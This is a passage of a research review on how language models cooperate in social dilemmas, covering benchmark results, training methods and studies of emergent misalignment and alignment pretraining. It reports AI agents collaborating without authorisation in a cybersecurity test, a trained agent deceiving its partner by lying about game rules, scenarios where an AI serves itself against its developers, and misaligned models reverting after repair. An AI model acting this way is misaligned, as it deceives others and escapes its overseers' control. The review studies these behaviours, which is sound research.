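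The averages are not entirely comparable because the models had different opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and played each game only once against each strategy.

We can estimate how much partners' behavior matters by comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model that averaged 39.8% cooperation. Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in 50%. If both models had faced partners who cooperated half the time, and had responded to cooperation and defection as before, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, reducing the gap from 32 points to 12. This adjustment is probably too large, because a tit-for-tat partner cooperates more with a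 more cooperative model. Partners' behavior doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it almost always defected even after they had cooperated.

Cooperation also changed between generations, falling among OpenAI's small models and rising among Google's Flash models. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, an eightfold decline overall. Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller type of model. Google's rate rose from 8.3% in Flash version 2.0 to 28.5% in version 2.5 and 56.8% in version 3. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated only 35.7% of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro.

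The two companies' models moved in opposite directions, which we would not expect if newer models had just become better or worse at understanding these games. A more plausible explanation is that each company changed how it trained its models. Affonso goes further and writes that the developer explains more of the variation than size, reasoning or generation. The published summary doesn't establish this. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so it is hard to predict how often a model will cooperate from which of these companies made it.

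### When defecting is the skilled move

The prompts in Affonso's games gave the number of rounds, usually ten. Backward induction from the last round therefore favours defecting throughout against a partner who reasons the same way, so a low rate of cooperation isn't evidence that a model plays badly.

Against other partners, always defecting can earn far fewer points than cooperating. In the standard version that Affonso used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 9 and always defecting earns 10. GPT-5 Nano's strategy is therefore sensible if its partner is expected to defect,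 but poor if the partner would have returned its cooperation.

Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the ideal reply to tit-for-tat. It cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth rounds, so it evidently used the number of rounds remaining. This drop to zero would be hard to explain if the model had misunderstood the game. In human experiments, cooperation in the last round usually settles between 10% and 20%.

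Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, even though defecting could no longer be punished. Affonso interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, partly because the model's explanations still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, but accepts that the model may not have applied backward induction. The games can't show whether a model sees that it would gain by defecting and cooperates anyway, or doesn't look for that gain.

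A better test of ability would give the model an explicit goal. If GPT-5 Nano cooperated when asked to maximise the two players' total score, we would know that it was able to cooperate. Affonso planned to vary the stated goals and the story around the games, but did not run these versions at scale.

Another way to test skill separately is to ask a model about its partner. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from 2026, discusses GPT-4's behaviour in a game where two players each have a favourite option but both do better by choosing the same one. It reports that GPT-4 could predict an alternating pattern when asked but did not act on the prediction. The model had the relevant skill, but playing the game did not elicit it, so it would be odd to call this either inability or unwillingness.

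### Larger models that cooperate more

Affonso also provides the best evidence in this section that size helps models cooperate. The full GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%. GPT-5 Mini cooperated slightly more than GPT-5 Nano. Among Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 averaged 39.8%, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 averaged 69.0% and 70.4%.

The difference in partners described above affects some of these comparisons, but larger models still cooperated more when we look only at moves that followed a partner's cooperation. On those moves, the GPT-4.1 models cooperated 72%, 63% and 35% of the time, from largest to smallest. Opus 4.5 cooperated 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 models are an exception, since the smaller Flash and the larger Pro had almost the same average.

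Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms they absorbed in pretraining. If so, limited capacity could restrict how well the smallest models cooperate. But developers often train the small members of a family differently, for instance by having them imitate a larger one, so comparing models within a family doesn't isolate the effect of size. A small model that defects might also start to cooperate if it were prompted differently or trained further.

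### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics and programming. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models cooperated less than models that answer more directly, although we might expect longer reasoning to reveal the value of cooperating.

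Seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the agents. This is a social dilemma because a contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but returns only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it up.

Before contributing, the agents chose between two groups. In one, members could later spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. The rules included an extra 20 tokens for this. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and nobody spent anything on sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed or spent anything.

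| Model | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The top four models are the ones that do not produce a long chain of reasoning, and none of their agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer. By contrast, 69% of contributions by o1-mini agents were that low. People in an earlier experiment with similar rules contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They relied more on punishment than on rewards, while all the language models used rewards more than punishment.

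Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Agents made arguments about cooperation much more often in groups whose contributions rose over time, and referred to free-riding and equilibrium strategies more often in groups whose contributions fell. An o1-mini agent wrote, correctly, that in a group without sanctions it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

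A Llama agent, by contrast, argued that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. With a return of 0.23, contributing directly lowers the agent's earnings, although rewards from other members might make up for the loss. Some of Llama's generosity may therefore have come from misunderstanding the incentives. How much an agent cooperates doesn't by itself establish whether it is disposed to cooperate or has the skill to do so.

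The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the others came from three companies, and the two groups also differed in their other training. The o1-preview and o3-mini high-effort figures each come from a single run. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the payoffs and the wording for Llama and o1-mini, and the difference between those two models largely remained.

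The contributions of o3-mini agents were larger at higher reasoning effort, rising from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort. This is the closest the study comes to evidence that reasoning helps cooperation. But earnings fell as contributions rose, and at high effort agents earned less than the 40 tokens they could have had by doing nothing. This is probably because of punishment. At low effort, agents punished each other about once for every five rewards, and at high effort, they punished almost as often as they rewarded.

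Affonso's results allow a more direct comparison, because two models played both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with it and 39.8% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for DeepSeek-V3. In the free-sharing game, Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, did best. Together, these studies give little reason to think that reasoning generally makes models less cooperative, though it can help a model find the argument for defecting.

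The two studies also report very different results for Llama 3.3 70B. It contributed 94% of its tokens in the public goods game with sanctions, but cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's ten games. In those games, it cooperated more after a partner had defected than after one had cooperated. The partners, payoffs and prompts all differed between the studies, and any of these could explain the gap, so neither number should be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

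### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these three studies. Tests from 2026 cover some of the newer models, but few of these tests separate willingness from ability.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in simulated populations playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, so the decline in OpenAI's small models up to GPT-5 may not continue, though the study used a different method from Affonso's.

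*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested still newer models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group that contributes too little risks losing what its members have kept. Results for mixed groups depended heavily on which models were in them. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 scored 100% whatever the mixture, while groups of Gemini and Qwen3-235B scored 9% overall. A model's results when it plays only with copies of itself may therefore be a poor guide to its results with other models.

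Two recent benchmarks mainly measure skill. *CLASHarness* (2026) sets computer tasks involving conflicts between several agents. GPT-6 Astra passed 28.7% of them, more than any other model listed, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24.5% and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna passed 19.8%. More capable models thus tended to do better, but even the best failed most of the tasks. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that plan tasks on a phone. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score but scored only 53.9% on working with sub-agents, compared with 68.5% for Claude Fable 5, so skill at working with other agents does not simply follow a model's general ability.

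*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of the 2026 tests for separating capacity from training. It uses much smaller models, from seven open families, with about 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each family, it compares the pretrained model with a version that its developers fine-tuned on demonstrations and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. None of this training was aimed at cooperation. The three versions have the same architecture and size, and so the same capacity.

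Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, so the models could not reason backward from a known final round. In one game, each of three players could pay a cost to benefit the other two. When the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost, the pretrained models paid on average 54% of the time, the fine-tuned ones 16% and the final versions 12%. Some further training had evidently made the models less cooperative, while their capacity stayed the same.

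But the pretrained models may not have been meaningfully cooperating. When the benefit fell to 1.1 times the cost, they still paid 54% of the time, which is close to chance and suggests that the payoffs had little effect on their choices. In several games, the trained versions responded more strongly to increases in the cost of cooperation or decreases in its benefit. Training may therefore have improved their understanding of the incentives as well as reducing their willingness to help.

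Liu and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the models could see. Showing the last forty rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 11 points in the final versions. These figures are averages over six games, and in five of the seven families the pretrained model cooperated more with the longer history.

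An earlier study, *The Memory Curse* (2026), found that this effect can be large in a single model. In one social dilemma, with explicit reasoning turned off, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one previous round and 25% when it saw eighty. Gemma-3-12B cooperated essentially all the time at either length. The longer record includes everything in the shorter one, so the model loses no information, though the relevant part may be harder to find. The longer record also gives the model more old defections to respond to, and two copies that respond to them can keep each other defecting.

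Outside these games, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had collaborated on a large scale without authorisation during a cybersecurity test. This is good evidence that recent agents can cooperate with each other, but it does not show that they would cooperate with the people responsible for them.

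## Training language models to cooperate

If brief further training makes a defecting language model cooperate without changing its size, the model already had enough capacity to cooperate. But its cooperation doesn't show what it has learnt. Suppose researchers train a model on the prisoner's dilemma, with A as the label for cooperating and B for defecting, until it always chooses A. The table gives three rules it could have learnt. All three fit the training perfectly, so the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Researchers can tell them apart only by changing the game.

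| Rule the model learnt | Original game | Labels swapped | New game where cooperating lowers the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Raise the pair's total | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They used reinforcement learning with moral rewards. One reward, based on duty, penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Another, based on utilitarianism, was the sum of both players' points.

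These rewards favour different strategies. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), cooperating adds 2 to the utilitarian reward whatever the partner does, so the model should cooperate even with a defector. The duty-based reward doesn't penalise defecting after the partner has defected, so tit-for-tat and always cooperating satisfy it equally well. Which of the two the model learns depends on its bias.

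Tennant and colleagues also rewarded the model for its own points until it developed a selfish strategy, then switched to a moral reward. The model unlearnt the selfish strategy. Its size had not changed, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it had played selfishly.

Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other simple games. But the utilitarian model cooperated even where doing so lowered the pair's total, so it had not learnt the principle behind its reward. Its behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the labels, so it seems to have learnt some mixture of cooperating and preferring a label. A larger model might have inferred the principle from the same rewards, but we can't tell from this experiment.

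### What ordinary reinforcement learning does

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when models play each other and each is trained only to raise its own score. They trained several families of open models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, using low-rank adaptation, which learns a compact correction to a model's parameters. Developers can add this correction to the existing parameters without making the model larger.

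The models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels and two games about dividing goods. In one of these, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only its own hand. The players exchange messages and then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

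If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less asks for none, the other gets 100 points. The players are equally likely to have the better hand, so if each asks for none when its hand is worse, both can average 50 points over many rounds.

Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with scores higher than mutual defection would give them, but lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other their hands, then asked for all the coins. They could evidently share the information they needed to cooperate, but they finished with only about half the points they could have had.

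When Piche and colleagues instead rewarded each agent for the pair's total, the agents averaged 49.9 points when they played each other, almost the maximum, but greedy agents exploited them easily.

### Cooperation that resists exploitation

To get cooperation without this weakness, the researchers used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. The method starts from the *advantage* of a move, meaning how much better the move turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Leaving out the discount for older rounds, Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage with

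own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages,

where β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose a move costs the agent 1 and benefits its partner by 3, and β is 0.5. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training encourages the generous move. If they add up to −2, the total is −4, so training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when things have gone well and to stop helping when they have gone badly.

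The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters.

| How the agent trained | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| On the pair's total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

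Agents trained with Advantage Alignment got most of the benefit of cooperation and lost little to greedy partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with partners that always cooperated, and a partner that always defected could exploit them only in the first round.

A harder test is to train a new agent to beat a fixed opponent. Piche and colleagues first did this against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to take more than its share. It sometimes made its hand appear better by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. When the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learnt to cooperate because it could not earn more any other way. GPT-OSS-120B has more than ten times as many parameters as the Advantage Alignment agent.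 The comparison isn't entirely fair, since only the smaller model had trained on the game, but it does show that size alone gives little protection against exploitation.

The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues also tried it on a different model, Olmo3 7B, without adjusting the settings, and in all three runs the model ended up producing malformed text.

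They also removed the added term but still had agents sometimes play against earlier versions of themselves, and all the runs became greedy. By contrast, the small networks that Weis and colleagues trained learnt to cooperate without such a term when they met varied partners. The results may differ because an agent's earlier versions probably behave much more alike than the random memory-one players in that experiment, and because the two studies used very different networks.

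Advantage Alignment changed the learning rule while keeping the payoffs and the model the same, and this change affected whether the agents ended up defecting or reciprocating. The result is therefore evidence about inductive bias, but not purely, because the term added to the learning rule also gives the learner information about its partner's rewards that an ordinary learner never receives.

### Pretraining text as a starting point

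The Qwen and Llama models brought habits from their earlier training into these games. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested how much such habits depend on pretraining text. The researchers pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and changed only the text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

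The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, with thousands of documents for each. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, which served the AI against its developers' wishes.

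| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered. Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had little tendency either way, while adding the good examples produced a clear one.

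All four models then went through the same further training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The same later training therefore left a large difference between models with the same capacity, as we would expect if pretraining had given them different priors. Contrary to this pattern, the model that had read bad examples behaved better after further training than the model that had read ordinary text, perhaps because it could recognise bad behaviour more clearly and learn to avoid it.

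Good examples worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining as when they included them throughout. After further training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with the late examples, compared with 13.2% with examples throughout. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

In these scenarios, a model only picks one of two descriptions and gives up nothing by its choice. It could learn from the documents what a good AI is supposed to choose without being disposed to do the same when acting on its own. The researchers also trained each version only once because of the expense. They measured behaviour towards developers rather than cooperation between players, so documents about AI systems that reciprocate might have a weaker or stronger effect.

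### Whether narrow good training spreads

Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. But if a little narrow training in bad behaviour can have such broad effects, a little training in good behaviour might too.

Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and helped discover emergent misalignment, expects that training a misaligned model on very ethical behaviour in one narrow area would make it behave more ethically elsewhere (interview with Qureshi, 2026). His explanation is that a chatbot plays the character of an assistant, and training changes what kind of character it plays. Pretraining text contains many people who are bad in general, but very few who write sabotaged computer code and are kind and honest in everything else. Training a model to write such code therefore makes the generally bad character more probable.

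Two experiments support Evans's expectation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct answers could suppress emergent misalignment, even when they were on a different subject from the bad ones. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues started with a model that had learnt to follow instructions but had no safety training. They trained it on 500 examples of good responses to requests about either harassment or illegal acts, along with 500 ordinary helpful answers. The model then did better on a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds they had removed from the training examples.

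Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the good responses according to one of four sets of principles, three of them based on ethical theories. For example, a model trained on responses that weighed consequences later agreed more with statements about judging acts by their consequences than with those about following moral rules. This suggests that it had learnt more than how to answer one kind of request. The set of principles that worked best with broad training did not always work best with narrow training, which we would expect if pretraining makes some sets easier to extend to new cases.

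However, refusing is often a good response to a harmful request, so a model could do better on many kinds of harmful request just by refusing more often. A habit of refusing would not help anyone in a social dilemma. Pretraining text may also affect cooperation and misalignment differently. Human writing may contain few people who sabotage code but are otherwise saintly, but it contains many who help their colleagues and compete hard with their rivals. By Evans's own reasoning, a model that learns to cooperate in one setting could therefore assign a fairly high probability to a selectively cooperative character.

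Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model switches to a different character. Before the narrow training, they measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training prompts in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The closer a test prompt was to the average training prompt, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, but it looks stronger than it would for single prompts because they grouped similar prompts and reported the layer of the network with the strongest correlation. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern.

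The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code, or bad code as advice, without changing its content, emergent misalignment fell by about half on average. If cooperation generalizes the same way, training on games with payoff tables may do little to make a model cooperate in a negotiation by email, even though both pose the same dilemma.

### Measuring a bias directly

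In all of these experiments, researchers infer a bias from how a trained model behaves. They can also measure it by comparing two solutions that fit the same training data, one broad and one narrow. For example, training a model on bad financial advice could make it give bad advice on every subject or only on finance. Each solution is a change to the model's original parameters.

One measure is efficiency, which the researchers test by scaling the parameter changes for the broad and narrow solutions to the same size and checking which fits the training data better. If the broad solution fits perfectly with a change of size 2 but the narrow one needs a change of size 4, the broad one is more efficient. Training starts from the original parameters and moves in small steps, so it will tend to reach the broad solution sooner.

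The other measure is stability. The researchers add random changes of the same size to both solutions and see which one's errors increase more. Training is noisy, so a solution that small changes can ruin is hard to reach and keep. This is also why transformers seldom learn PARITY on long inputs.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues, which used measures of efficiency and stability and found that general misalignment is much easier to reach than narrow misalignment. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in another way, by repeatedly training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. No run fitted the advice at least as well as another run while behaving clearly better on other subjects. The apparent differences between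 runs shrank as they added more test questions.

This result is consistent with a strong bias towards the broad solution, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The runs may all have reached much the same solution, and nothing in their training discouraged bad behaviour outside finance. A narrow solution could exist that these training schedules would never reach.

To make the direct comparison for cooperation, researchers would need a model that cooperates narrowly. They could train it to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma while penalising changes in how it plays other games. They would also train a second model to cooperate in many games, check that both fitted the prisoner's dilemma equally well, and then compare their efficiency and stability. The training data would have to come from recorded games, because a partner that was still learning would change what counted as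 a good fit. Researchers would also need to separate two versions of broad cooperation, one that cooperates with everyone and one that retaliates against defectors, since one might be much easier to learn than the other. Repeating the comparison with models of several sizes would show whether larger models have a stronger bias towards cooperating broadly.

### Whether trained cooperation is a surface habit

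A model that has learnt to cooperate in training may do so only when the prompts are familiar, the stakes are low or its partner can retaliate. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on how closely a prompt resembles its training data. Evans told Qureshi that his team trained a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave sensible advice such as freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

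His team also tried to repair misaligned models by training them further on good examples. The models then passed ordinary tests but often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. This makes the quick repairs in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* less reassuring. Similarly, Tennant and colleagues' model might still defect after unlearning its selfish strategy if a prompt resembled its earlier training.

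Old tendencies can also return without such a prompt. Tice and colleagues cite a finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour from pretraining. This resembles instinctive drift in animals. In Tice and colleagues' own experiment, the model first trained on good examples became slightly more misaligned during later training. They suggest that the later training focused on a different kind of safety, such as refusing to help with weapons.

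Most evidence about higher stakes comes from models that had not been trained on social dilemmas. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) set the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in situations with an explicit moral norm, and sometimes made an agent's survival depend on its earnings. Models often failed to follow the norm, especially when following it left them worse off. Any good conduct they had learnt in ordinary training therefore depended on the incentives, but a model trained on these dilemmas might follow the norm more reliably.

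Piche and colleagues provide the best evidence about unfamiliar partners. Their Advantage Alignment agents kept most of what they had when they played greedy agents that had trained separately, and they returned to cooperation when a partner did. But Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game, so these results don't show that an agent would also reciprocate in a game it had never played.

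The same agents took advantage of partners that never retaliated. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 44.9 points against agents trained on the pair's total, which averaged 37.1. In the other bargaining game, which has no messages, they averaged 134 points against a partner programmed always to cooperate, which averaged about 103. With each other they averaged about 110. These agents had learnt a robust strategy for getting others to cooperate, but they helped less when their partner could not punish them. Soares would predict this of agents that learn to be good partners without becoming kind.
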